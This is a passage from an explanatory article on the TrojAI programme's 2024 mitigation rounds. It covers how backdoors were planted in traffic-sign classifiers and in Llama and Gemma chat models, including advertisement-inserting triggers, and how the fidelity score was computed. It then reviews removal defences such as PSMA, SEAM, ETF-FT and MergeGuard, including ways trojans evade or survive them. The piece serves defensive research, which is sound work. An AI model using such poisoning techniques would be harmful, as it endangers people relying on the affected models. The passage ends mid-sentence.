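# The TrojAI mitigation rounds: removing trojans from AI models while keeping clean accuracy

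## What the rounds asked for and how entries were scored

TrojAI was a research programme on *trojans*, or backdoors, in AI models. A trojan is a hidden malicious behaviour that somebody plants in a model, and it stays dormant until a particular pattern, the *trigger*, appears in the input. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran the programme, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the testing. For most of the programme, TrojAI paid teams to write software that could tell whether a model had a trojan. Two rounds in 2024, one on image classifiers and one on large language models, set a harder task, called *mitigation*. The software had to take a model that might have a trojan and return a version in which the trojan no longer worked but everything else still did.

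NIST's *TrojAI* (2019), an introduction to the programme, gives the standard example. An attacker adds a few pictures to the training data of a traffic sign classifier, showing stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but when the attacker puts a sticky note on a real stop sign, a self-driving car that relies on the model drives past without stopping. The yellow square is the trigger, and the misreading is the trojan. The classifier is now a *poisoned model*, as opposed to a *clean model*, which is trained without tampering. If the attacker puts the trigger on 100 stop signs and the model classifies 90 of them as speed limit signs, its *attack success rate* (ASR) is 0.90. Its *clean accuracy* is the share of pictures without the trigger that it classifies correctly.

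A poisoned model can have excellent clean accuracy, and a competent attacker will make sure that it does. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024), a programme summary, adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the model's misbehaviour would make its owners suspicious. Ordinary testing is therefore a poor way to find a trojan. A trojan also does not have to work every time. In an interview with AFCEA, a defence communications and electronics association, programme manager Kristopher Reese estimated that some test models had attack success rates of 90–95%.

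### From detection to mitigation

TrojAI was announced in February 2019 and began in 2020, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). At first its only goal was detection. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI model and to mitigation. The practical reason for adding mitigation was that an owner who only knows that a model has been flagged can do nothing but throw away an expensive asset. The theoretical reason was work by Goldwasser and colleagues, which the report cites as evidence that a defender might be able to neutralise a backdoor without first being able to detect it. Mitigation remained a small part of the programme, and only two of the 28 datasets listed in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* are for it.

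TrojAI assumed throughout that the defender receives a finished model and has never seen its training data. Organisations are normally in this position when they buy a model from a vendor, download one from a public repository or adapt someone else's. Even a developer with access to the data would struggle to check it, because modern training sets are vast and partly crowdsourced. IARPA calls them impractical to secure or monitor. Trojans may also survive transfer learning, in which a developer retrains a published model for a new task.

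Under this assumption, the defender cannot search the training set for stop signs with yellow squares, or delete the bad examples and train again. The defender also does not know what the trigger looks like, which behaviour it sets off, or whether there is a trigger at all. The defender can only inspect and change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run the model on whatever inputs they can find.

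Reese and colleagues write that mitigation under these conditions always reduces clean accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean to begin with. If the model was poisoned, nobody can guarantee that mitigation has removed the whole trojan. The trojan may just fire less often, or do less harm when it fires.

### How a round ran

Each round had three phases. In the first, NIST took a clean dataset, chose a way of poisoning it, made a poisoned copy, and trained many models on one version or the other. It also kept back clean and triggered examples for later use.

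The second phase was for the *performers*, the research teams that IARPA funded. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led these teams, most of them with university partners. Each team's software received a model with no label showing whether it was poisoned, and returned a mitigated model. NIST then ran that model on the clean and triggered examples it had kept. Since NIST knew which examples were which, it could measure how much of the trojan remained and how much ordinary ability the model had lost.

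The protocol leaves open how much data the software gets along with the model. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluator may supply clean or poisoned examples, labelled or unlabelled, in any quantity, or none. This choice largely determines how hard the task is. With a few hundred clean images, a method can retrain the model or learn what normal inputs look like. A single example marked as containing the trigger nearly reveals the trigger.

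Teams could mitigate a model by changing its weights. The protocol also let them leave the weights alone and add code that runs every time somebody uses the model, for instance to reject a suspicious input or alter it before the model processes it. NIST ran such code as part of the entry. Reese and colleagues mention two tracks, "freestyle" and "weight-only", which they associate respectively with the best possible effectiveness and with "deployment minded conditions", but they don't give the rules for either. The names suggest that freestyle entries could use added code while weight-only entries had to make the whole repair in the weights. The difference matters to users because a model with repaired weights needs no extra computation to run and can be copied and passed on like any other model, whereas a filter protects the model only as long as everyone who runs it keeps the filter attached.

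NIST scored entries on models the teams never saw, a *sequestered test set* kept on its own server. Each team submitted its software as a container, a single file that packs a program together with everything it needs to run. NIST's *Submission*, instructions written for the detection rounds, describes a virtual machine with no network connection and with the software's logs suppressed, so that nothing about the test models could leak. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST withheld the test models because researchers might have worked out the answers by hand, and the programme wanted tools that run without supervision.

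Most TrojAI rounds had a public training set of models, a sequestered test set and a further holdout set, but neither mitigation round had a holdout set. Teams could submit repeatedly to the test set, subject to a rate limit, and the leaderboard highlighted each team's best result, so a team could tune its software to the test set without ever seeing it. For one of the early image rounds, the testers checked for this by comparing scores on the test and holdout sets, and they found no sign of it. They could not make that comparison for the mitigation rounds.

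### The two sets of models

Reese and colleagues count 287 training models and 24 test models in the image round, *mitigation-image-classification-jun2024*. NIST's catalogue entry for the training set, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, lists 288 models. Its entry for the test set, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), also lists 288, but it describes the contents as "the training data", so somebody probably copied the text from the training entry without changing the number. The figure of 24 test models is therefore much more credible.

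Both entries say that a "known percentage" of the models are poisoned but don't give the percentage. Roughly half of the models across the whole programme had trojans. The entries don't describe the triggers, but Reese and colleagues explain how the programme made triggers for its image classifiers in general. In the early rounds, NIST pasted a traffic sign onto a street scene and added a coloured polygon to the sign or the background. Some later triggers were Instagram-style filters, such as a sepia tone, that changed the colour of the whole picture.

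Many of these triggers were also *class-conditional*, meaning they worked on only one class of sign. A red polygon might make a model classify class 2 signs as class 3 but have no effect on other signs. To train a model to do this, NIST also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left their labels correct. One model could have up to four such triggers, each with its own source and target class. This makes a defender's work harder, because a defender who tests a suspicious patch on the wrong class of sign will see normal behaviour.

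The language-model round gave the teams far less to learn from. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the round's documentation page, lists two training models, one clean and one poisoned, and 21 test models. All derive from two openly available chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (about eight billion parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2b-it (about two billion). NIST trained them further on 20,000 instruction prompts from a customised version of OpenOrca, a public collection of questions and answers. It inserted the trigger at a random place in the prompt. NIST aimed for attack success rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, give or take 10%, so some trojans worked only about half the time even before mitigation.

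The planted behaviour in these models was subtler than a wrong label. In an earlier language-model round, NIST had trained models to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response, but the models could reveal the trigger. Given the word "mercury", one of them would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", because those words had appeared together so often during the poisoning. NIST then kept a fixed word or phrase as the trigger but replaced the fixed response with a change in the content of the answer. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the model answers the user's question correctly and then adds an advertisement for a related fictional product. The poisoned models also generated advertisements that were not in their training data, so a defender has no fixed string to look for in the output.

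The software had one hour of computing time for each test model and received only the model itself. NIST kept 100 test prompts per model for the evaluation and withheld them while the software ran. The machine had no network connection, so a team that wanted to use ordinary text would have had to pack it into the container beforehand.

### Fidelity

The main score in both rounds is called *fidelity*. For a poisoned model it is the product of two fractions:

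fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before] × [clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before]

The first fraction is the share of the trojan that the software removed, and the second is the share of clean accuracy that it kept. Suppose a classifier has an ASR of 0.80 and a clean accuracy of 0.95 before mitigation, and 0.20 and 0.90 after. The software has removed 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75 of the trojan and kept 0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 0.947 of the clean accuracy, so fidelity is 0.75 × 0.947 = 0.71.

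A chat model has no single clean accuracy, so NIST used MMLU scores instead for the language round. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. It is convenient but narrow, since a model could lose much of its ability to write or follow instructions and still choose the right answers.

The first fraction is meaningless for a clean model, which has no trojan to remove. Reese and colleagues set it to 1, so a clean model's fidelity is the share of its performance that survives. This is a reasonable way to penalise software that damages clean models, but it also rewards entries that do nothing. An entry that returns every model unchanged gets 0 for each poisoned model and 1 for each clean one, so its average, the *do-nothing score*, equals the share of clean models in the test set. If half of the models are clean, the do-nothing score is 0.5.

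The leaderboard for the language round shows that the average fidelity includes clean models. NIST's page for the round seems to contradict this, since it describes the metric as concerning poisoned models, which would give an entry that did nothing a score of 0. But in the leaderboard, which Reese and colleagues reproduce, NIST's own example software left the average ASR at 0.76 and has a fidelity of 0.45. Because no model can start with an ASR above 1, that entry could have earned at most about 0.24 on poisoned models alone.

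The number of clean models can be worked out from the same table, which lists average MMLU for the poisoned models, the clean models and all models together. In the example software's row these are 0.59136, 0.58973 and 0.59066. The overall average lies 57% of the way from the clean average to the poisoned one, which for 21 models means 12 poisoned and 9 clean. Other rows give the same split. Doing nothing would therefore have scored 9 ÷ 21, or 0.43, in the language round, so any fidelity from that round should be compared with 0.43 rather than zero.

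A few invented cases show how the formula behaves for single models.

| Case | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy or MMLU before and after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Poisoned model, unchanged | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0 |
| Clean model, unchanged | none | 0.95, 0.95 | 1 |
| Half the trojan removed at no cost | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 |
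| Whole trojan removed, half the accuracy lost | 0.80, 0 | 0.95, 0.475 | 0.50 |
| Language model reduced to guessing | 0.80, 0 | 0.59, 0.25 | 0.42 |

Of the two cases that score 0.50, one is a fully capable model that still produces the attacker's chosen output on two in five triggered inputs, and the other is safe but close to useless. A hospital and a spam-filter operator would choose differently between them, but both models get the same score. Multiplying the two quantities always allows a gain in one to offset a loss in the other. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a later contest in removing backdoors, scored entries by the geometric mean of usefulness and mitigation, which is the square root of their product and would produce the same tie.

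The last row of the table shows a problem specific to the language round. Random guessing gets a quarter of MMLU's questions right, and the formula does not subtract that quarter. The round's models seem to have started with an MMLU score of about 0.59, judging by the entries that changed them least. Software that reduced every model to guessing and removed its response to the trigger would keep 0.25 ÷ 0.59 of the MMLU term and score 0.42 on poisoned and clean models alike, almost the same as doing nothing. An entry with a fidelity near 0.43 might therefore have left all the models alone or ruined all of them. The leaderboard lists the remaining ASR and average MMLU separately, so readers can check which happened.

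The first fraction is relative, so it also doesn't show how dangerous the repaired model still is. Halving how often a trojan fires earns the same credit whether the rate falls from 95% of triggered prompts to 47.5% or from 50% to 25%. This matters because the round deliberately mixed weak and strong trojans.

Averaging scores across models can also hide total failures. Ten poisoned models at 0.9 each have the same mean as nine perfect repairs and one total failure. A buyer with a single model to deploy would want to know how likely a total failure is, and the leaderboard's side figures would not help because they are also averages. The test sets were small enough that one model counts for about 4% of the weight in the image round's average and nearly 5% in the language round's. Each language model was tested on at most 100 prompts, so an ASR near 0.5 has a standard error of at least five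 percentage points, and a small difference between two entries may be due to chance.

Reese and colleagues sensibly let the end user decide how much of the trojan can remain and how much accuracy can be lost. But to apply these limits, the user needs both numbers for their particular model, and an average fidelity doesn't provide either of them.

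## Screening inputs and correcting activations: the image round

The method with the best published score in the image round acts while the poisoned model runs and never changes its weights. Reese and colleagues call the two established kinds of runtime defence *sample rejection*, which refuses suspicious inputs, and *input purification*, which alters inputs in the hope of disrupting any trigger.

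A defender who inspects a model's weights has to look for a trojan without seeing the trigger. A run-time filter has an advantage because it only has to act when the trigger is in the input. However, it also has to judge every ordinary input, and each false alarm lowers clean accuracy.

### Disturbing the input

A trigger has to override everything else in the picture. The yellow square on a stop sign must make the classifier ignore the sign's shape, colour and lettering. An older defence called STRIP uses this property by blending other pictures into the input and measuring how uncertain the model becomes. Blending should make the model less certain about an ordinary stop sign. If the model stays confident, something in the input is probably overriding the rest.

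Yudin and Izmailov's *DUBIOUS* (2023) and *DBMAP* (2024), two screening methods from Peraton, generalise the idea. Each method disturbs some clean samples in many ways and records statistics of the model's output, such as its *logits* (the raw scores it gives each class). These statistics define a region of normal responses. The method then computes the same statistics for each new input and rejects the input if they fall too far outside that region.

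This works with any model architecture and any kind of data, and it needs no example of a trigger. But Reese and colleagues say it is more accurate when the user makes assumptions about the trigger, such as that it is an Instagram-style filter and not a polygon. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore has to choose between a general screen that misses more and a specialised one that may be designed for the wrong type of trigger. Reese and colleagues give no image-round score for DUBIOUS or DBMAP, and don't say that Peraton used either in the round.

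Boston University reportedly used a related check there, based on *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network. The software runs the input once normally and five times with dropout, then compares the model's normal confidence with its average confidence over the five dropout runs. In an invented example, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.75 for an ordinary picture, but only from 0.99 to 0.97 for a triggered one. The software would reject the triggered picture because its drop is below a threshold set between the two.

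The check depends on triggered inputs being steadier than clean ones. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* later provided some evidence for this from a different kind of model, one that processes both pictures and text. When a picture contained a trigger, changes to the text affected these models much less than usual, and their confidence stayed abnormally stable even when the changes were drastic. This evidence doesn't show how well the dropout check did on traffic signs, and no score for that has appeared.

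Boston University also worked on attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the model's decision. A small patch that contributes more than the rest of a sign is suspicious. The score Reese and colleagues give for this approach comes from a detection round on models that classify PDF files, so it is weak evidence of how well the approach would work for mitigation in images.

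### Blurring the trigger

Boston University's other entry in the image round was Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The reasoning is that triggers tend to be *high-frequency* patterns, meaning fine detail and sharp edges, which blurring smooths out. The team also explored a more selective version that used a Fourier transform to split the picture into coarse and fine components, deleted the fine ones, and converted the rest back into a picture. Reese and colleagues don't say whether the team used this version in the round.

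Blurring takes little compute and needs no clean data, but it can fail in obvious ways. A sepia tone used as a trigger has no fine detail to remove. A solid red polygon loses its crisp edges but remains a red blob, which may be enough to set off the trojan. Attackers can also design around the defence, and Reese and colleagues' literature survey includes an attack that hides the trigger in an image's low-frequency components. The blur also softens the digits on a speed limit sign with no trigger. Boston University's blur has no published score either, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much these problems affected its results.

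### Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis

In Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), SRI International trained a second neural network to recognise signs of a trojan inside the model being examined, rather than choosing a statistic by hand and setting a threshold.

Hand-designed statistics can work well. *The “Beatrix” Resurrections* (2022) used such statistics to detect triggers that vary from input to input, and reached an F1 score (which combines missed triggers and false alarms) of 91.1%, against 36.9% for the best earlier method. SRI favors learning the signature instead, arguing that a network trained on many poisoned and clean models can tailor it to the trojans in question and learn to cope with imperfect reference data.

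PSMA works on *activations*, the numbers that a model's internal units, or neurons, produce while processing an input. It uses the activations for the input in question and for a set of reference images, up to 300 in SRI's experiments. The reference images show which values are normal for each neuron in that model, since a value of 3.7 may be normal for one neuron and unusual for another.

From these, PSMA can produce either a decision to accept or reject the input, or a corrected set of activations. The corrected activations should lead the model to the right answer whether or not the input contains a trigger. With correction, the software doesn't have to refuse any inputs. For a moving car, correctly identifying a stop sign with a sticky note on it is far more useful than refusing to answer.

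The method needs the "permutation symmetric" property in its name because neurons in a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match produces a model that behaves identically. Neuron 12 in one classifier therefore doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the next, and a screening network that learned to rely on position 12 would be useless on a new model. The reference images have no natural order either, so the accept-or-reject decision must stay the same when the neurons or the references are shuffled. The corrected activations must also not depend on the order of the references, but they must follow the order of the neurons, because each corrected value has to go back to its own neuron.

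SRI built these rules into the network instead of hoping that it would learn them, which drastically reduces how much there is to learn. Take a function of N numbers that includes terms up to the second order. In general it has N² + N + 1 coefficients, which is 13 for three numbers and 1,001,001 for a thousand. If the order of the numbers must not matter, the function can only take this form:

y = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

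Every sum runs over all the numbers, so their order doesn't matter, and there are four coefficients for any N. PSMA's actual network is deeper but follows the same principle. It pairs the new input's activations with those of each reference image, giving a table with one row per reference and one column per neuron. Some layers process each cell separately, and others combine cells across rows and columns through sums and products. The network pools the whole table to reach a decision. When correcting the activations, it pools only over the references, which leaves one value per neuron.

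Having few coefficients matters because there are few poisoned models to train on. SRI trained PSMA on 288 street sign classifiers from a TrojAI detection round from September 2022, 144 of which had one or more patch triggers. The classifiers varied in architecture and in the signs they recognised. SRI used up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images per model, and drew the 300 reference images at random from all the models' clean images.

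### The scores

Reese and colleagues publish three results for the image round, all in a table about PSMA. The middle columns show accuracy on clean images.

| Method | ASR after mitigation | Clean accuracy, poisoned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejection | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correction | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 or 0.97 |

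They label the first column of figures "Poison acc", but it almost certainly shows ASR, because they treat lower values as better and call similar figures attack success rates elsewhere.

The source gives correction's fidelity as 0.94 in the text but 0.97 in the table. The other columns support 0.94 if half of the test models were clean and ASR and clean accuracy both started near 1, which fits Reese's estimate to AFCEA. Correction then scores 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 on poisoned models and 0.98 on clean ones, for an average of 0.94. The same assumptions reproduce the published scores for pruning and rejection, so they are probably about right. The 0.97 equals the average of the two clean accuracies, which may be how it got into the table.

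If half of the models were clean, doing nothing would have scored 0.50, only slightly below pruning's 0.52. For anyone whose model was already clean, pruning was much worse than doing nothing, because it cut clean accuracy to about half. It did remove most of the trojan behaviour, leaving an ASR close to that of PSMA's rejection. The two methods differ almost entirely in how much they damage ordinary performance.

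Rejection still lost about 9% of clean images on clean models and 16% on poisoned ones, assuming again that accuracy started near 1 and that refusing to classify a clean image counts as an error. It also let a fifth of the attacks through. Correction did better on every measure. With correction, a car shown 100 stop signs with the attacker's sticker would misread about 7 of them as the attacker intended, compared with perhaps more than 90 before. It would not necessarily read the other 93 correctly, because ASR counts only the attacker's chosen answer and the table doesn't give overall accuracy on triggered images.

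This is a very good result, but the comparison is weak and the test is small. Reese and colleagues call the pruning method "simple", and there is no score from a stronger method to compare with PSMA's. With only about 12 poisoned models in the test, an average ASR of 0.07 could mean that 11 trojans are gone and one still works more than 80% of the time.

### Changing the reference images

SRI also ran *ablations*, experiments that change one part of a method to find out how much that part matters. These used the September 2022 classifiers, not the mitigation round's models.

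PSMA's rejection decisions were 81% accurate with one reference image, 87% with ten, 89% with 100 and 90% with 300. A defender with a few dozen suitable images would lose little accuracy compared with one who had 300.

The kind of image mattered more, as SRI found when it tested correction with 300 references from different sources.

| Reference images | ASR | Clean accuracy, poisoned models | Clean accuracy, clean models |
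|---|---|---|---|
| All from the models' own domain | 0.178 | 0.972 | 0.969 |
| All from another domain | 0.290 | 0.902 | 0.912 |
| Five triggered images included, as in training | 0.198 | 0.958 | 0.967 |
| Five triggered images included, only at mitigation | 0.257 | 0.972 | 0.972 |

With reference images from the wrong domain, 29% of attacks succeeded instead of 18%, and clean accuracy fell by six or seven points. Reese and colleagues write that PSMA keeps the attack success rate (ASR) at 20% to 25% with poor references, but this range is lower than the 29% they measured. Including five triggered images among the 300 references raised ASR to 25.7%, so an attacker who can add a few images to the reference set gains some advantage. Most of that increase disappeared when PSMA was trained with contaminated references, which supports SRI's claim that it can learn to handle them.

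The first row casts the most doubt on the headline result. PSMA left an ASR of 0.178 with good references on the family of classifiers it was designed around, about two and a half times the 0.07 it achieved in the mitigation round. That gap is as large as the one between good and bad references, and Reese and colleagues don't explain it. The round's trojans may have been easier to suppress, or the lower ASR may be due to chance, since the round had a dozen poisoned models. Under the same assumptions as before, the ablation figures would give a fidelity of about 0.88. That is still far above anything else published for the round, and it is probably a safer guide than the headline result to how PSMA would perform on new street sign classifiers.

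### The need for poisoned examples

PSMA can protect a model without access to its trigger, but it needs a collection of other poisoned models, with triggered images for each. SRI had these because NIST had made them. Reese and colleagues themselves question whether a defence can realistically depend on poisoned examples, since attackers don't disclose their triggers and keep changing their methods.

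The objection is serious, but defenders can partly answer it by poisoning models themselves. For traffic signs, they can download TrojAI's poisoned models. For a classifier of medical scans, they would have to train a new collection, in a field where Reese and colleagues warn that even clean data can be expensive. Any collection they train will also contain only the triggers they thought of. PSMA learned from patch triggers, and its ablations varied the reference images but not the type of trigger, so they don't show how it would handle a colour filter or a trigger designed to evade it. The mitigation round did test PSMA on models outside its training collection, but NIST built those models from "a small set of model architectures" and hasn't described their triggers, so it is hard to say how far PSMA had to generalise.

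*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) assumes instead that a defender may be unable to obtain any data containing a trigger. Its method rejects suspicious inputs using only a few clean samples, without access to the model's weights or activations. DUBIOUS and DBMAP have similarly modest requirements. Without image-round scores for methods of this kind, we can't tell how much of PSMA's lead comes from its better design and how much from its richer training data.

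### Blocking a trojan and removing it

Researchers sometimes use the word "remove" for run-time defences too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a theoretical paper, offers a way to "immunize" a model and describes this as removing backdoors "during evaluation time". A person who only receives the model's answers may not care whether the trojan is still in the model, because it does not affect those answers if PSMA corrects the activations every time.

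The weights still contain the whole trojan, which matters a great deal to a developer who retrains the classifier for a new set of signs. Retraining also changes the activations, so the developer would have to run the reference images through the new model and check that PSMA still works. The correction also needs access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send inputs to a vendor's server and receive answers can't use it.

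Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A screen that needs little compute would reject suspicious inputs as they arrive, and a slower process would use the rejected inputs offline to correct the model. If the screen caught real attacks, the rejected inputs would include examples of the trigger, which a defender trying to repair the weights normally lacks.

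## Methods that rewrite the model's weights

A defender who repairs the weights usually has some clean data but no example of the trigger. Ordinary training corrects mistakes that appear in the training data, but clean data doesn't reveal the errors the trigger causes. Weight repair methods therefore disturb the network enough to break the trojan, then restore any accuracy on clean inputs lost in the process.

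### Pruning, fine-tuning and distillation

*Pruning* deletes neurons. It relies on the hypothesis that some parts of a poisoned network serve the main task and others serve the trojan. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) traces this hypothesis to the first work on backdoored image classifiers. If it is right, neurons that stay inactive on clean images may serve the trojan. But an inactive neuron may also detect something legitimate that the defender's few images don't contain, and one neuron may serve both tasks. Simple pruning did barely better than doing nothing in the image round. The usual version, *fine-pruning*, trains the model further after the deletions to recover accuracy.

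*Fine-tuning* continues training the model on clean examples without deleting anything. Training changes weights in response to errors, and a well-trained poisoned model makes very few errors on clean images, so the weights hardly change and the trojan can survive. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Selective Amnesia* that the trojan is most likely to survive when the clean data amount to less than 10% of the original training set.

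*Distillation* trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". A student trained from scratch on only clean inputs may not learn the trojan, because those inputs don't reveal how the teacher responds to the trigger. But it needs a lot of data to learn everything else. Researchers more often test Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which needs less data. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model to act as the teacher, then trains the original to match it. The student starts with the poisoned weights and the teacher is only as clean as fine-tuning made it, so NAD can have the same weakness as fine-tuning.

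Even these modest methods rely on a fair amount of data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which compares 11 defences, gives both fine-pruning and NAD 5% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 clean images from a training set of 50,000.

TrojAI's teams developed four methods intended to do better. The programme's final report describes them but gives no round scores for them. The figures below come from the teams' own papers, not from the leaderboard.

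### Forgetting the task and relearning it

Selective Amnesia (SEAM), by researchers at Indiana University on Peraton's team, avoids fine-tuning's problem by first making the model inaccurate. SEAM gives each image in a small clean set a random wrong label and trains the model on the result, drawing new wrong labels on every pass. It stops when accuracy collapses, to below 20% for a ten-class classifier, and then trains the model on correctly labelled clean images. Because the model makes many errors at the start of this retraining, its weights change a great deal, and nothing in the clean images teaches it the trojan again.

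The model relearns quickly because the forgetting step damages some layers more than others. Zhu and colleagues compared the layers of one network before and after this step and found that those near the output had changed most, while the early ones had changed little. The model can still extract useful features from a picture and mainly has to relearn which features go with which class.

The paper also offers a proof that random labels cause the most forgetting of an unknown trojan that a given clean dataset can produce. The proof replaces the network with a linear approximation around its current weights w₀:

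f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀)ᵀ(w − w₀)

It is a reason to expect the method to work, but not a guarantee that it will work on a real network, where the approximation may be poor after such large changes.

On a classifier of German traffic signs whose trigger imitated a reflection, SEAM cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.98% to 0.75%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.9%. With the same attack and type of network on CIFAR-10, it cut ASR from 100% to 2.1% and lowered accuracy by one point. Both tests used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for relearning. Clean models also lost only about one point of accuracy when SEAM was applied to them.

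Zhu and colleagues then ran SEAM on image and text models from five earlier TrojAI detection rounds, using clean data equal to 0.1% of each training set. SEAM scored between 88% and 93% on a measure they call Fidelity, against 63% to 73% for fine-pruning, and took under a minute per model, while fine-pruning took more than half an hour. Their Fidelity is clean accuracy after repair minus ASR after repair, divided by clean accuracy before repair, which differs from the mitigation rounds' measure of the same name. An untouched model with an accuracy of 0.95 and an ASR of 0.50 gets 0.47 on their measure and 0 on the rounds' measure, so SEAM's figures can't be compared with PSMA's.

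The relearning images must be clean. When 1% of them contained the trigger, Fidelity fell from 98% to 65%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM suppresses a trojan without fully erasing it, since the early layers survive. In their tests an attacker could revive the trojan by contaminating more than 4% of the data in a later round of fine-tuning.

SEAM doesn't suit every model. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes adapting it to a botnet detector with two classes, where a "random" wrong label is always the opposite label. The adaptation covered only a neural network, because fine-tuning has no clear equivalent for models such as random forests.

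### Resetting or merging the last layers

Two methods from the University of California San Diego (UCSD) concentrate on the end of the network, where it turns features into a decision.

The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights per class, which can be pictured as an arrow. The earlier layers turn each image into an arrow too, and the model picks the class whose arrow matches best. If training continues long after the model has stopped making mistakes on its training data, these arrows settle into a regular pattern called *neural collapse*. The arrows for all images of one class become nearly identical. The class arrows become equal in length and spread as far apart as possible, so that with K classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1). That angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight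 frame, or ETF.

A trojan doesn't fit this pattern well, because the model has to assign any picture with the trigger to one target class, whatever the picture shows. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) compared clean and poisoned models and found that poisoning generally weakened the symmetry. The target class tended to have a shorter arrow. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, the relative spread in arrow lengths rose from 0.009 in a clean model to 0.053 in one with 5% poisoned data. Some of their other measures barely changed, and a few were slightly more symmetric in the poisoned model, so the evidence is a better reason to try restoring the symmetry than to use it to detect trojans.

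Their repair, ETF-FT, replaces the last layer with a randomly oriented ETF, freezes it, and fine-tunes all the other layers on clean data. This removes the old layer's distortion, and freezing the new layer keeps the distortion from returning. The earlier layers' outputs no longer line up with the last layer's arrows, so those layers have to change substantially, which they don't do under plain fine-tuning. The results below are for CIFAR-10. "TrojanNN" is an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. A vision transformer processes a picture as a sequence of small squares, much as a language model processes words.

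| Trigger and model | Clean data | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ResNet-18 | 5% | 95.1%, 2.9% | 89.0%, 91.8% |
| Patch, ResNet-18 | 1% | 95.1%, 4.2% | 89.0%, 90.2% |
| TrojanNN, ResNet-18 | 5% | 99.9%, 0.04% | 91.2%, 92.4% |
| Patch, vision transformer | 5% | 87.1%, 1.2% | 95.4%, 92.0% |
| Patch, vision transformer | 1% | 87.1%, 1.6% | 95.4%, 87.6% |
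| TrojanNN, vision transformer | 5% | 100%, 10.8% | 96.7%, 95.3% |

The ResNet figures are averages of ten runs, but each transformer figure comes from a single run. With little data, the transformer reached a low ASR but lost nearly eight points of accuracy.

ETF-FT worked less well on Instagram-style filters. Accuracy fell by about eight points, to 85%. The remaining ASR averaged 14.9% for the Gotham filter and varied widely between runs. For the Lomo filter it was 2.3%, but plain fine-tuning reached 3.6% and kept accuracy near 90%. Gu and colleagues call their method effective on filters. That is true of ASR on Lomo, but most users would probably prefer the plain fine-tuned model there.

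MergeGuard, UCSD's other method, removes layers outright. Between two layers a network normally applies a non-linear function, without which the pair could do no more than one layer can. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar (2025), in *MergeGuard*, use a function with an adjustable slope α for negative inputs:

PReLU(x) = max(0, x) + α min(0, x)

When α reaches 1, the function returns its input unchanged, and the two layers collapse into one:

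W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

MergeGuard fine-tunes the model on clean data with a penalty of (1 − α)², which pushes α towards 1, and then merges the layers. The penalty forces large weight changes, while training on clean data maintains accuracy. The method targets the last few layers because earlier work conjectured that trojans are located there. On a vision transformer, it also shrank the model by about 15%. Merging convolutional layers can make a model larger, since two 3×3 filters combine into one 5×5 filter.

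The table gives averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data available to each defence. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model while perturbing its weights to dislodge the trojan. Neural Cleanse first tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to one class.

| Method | ResNet-18: ASR | ResNet-18: accuracy | Transformer: ASR | Transformer: accuracy |
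|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.7% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.3% | 87.6% | 36.3% | 94.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 33.8% | 91.4% | 51.8% | 83.8% |
| FT-SAM | 3.4% | 91.1% | 81.9% | 96.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 39.8% | 88.3% | 25.8% | 96.8% |
| MergeGuard | 4.1% | 89.9% | 5.2% | 93.2% |

MergeGuard did no better than FT-SAM on the ResNet. It did better than the other methods on the transformer, where each of them either failed completely against at least one attack or left a large part of the trojan in place. MergeGuard did worst against the simplest trigger, a plain patch, which still worked 11% of the time on both networks.

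I would not lean on the competitors' figures in either UCSD paper, and a direct comparison shows why.

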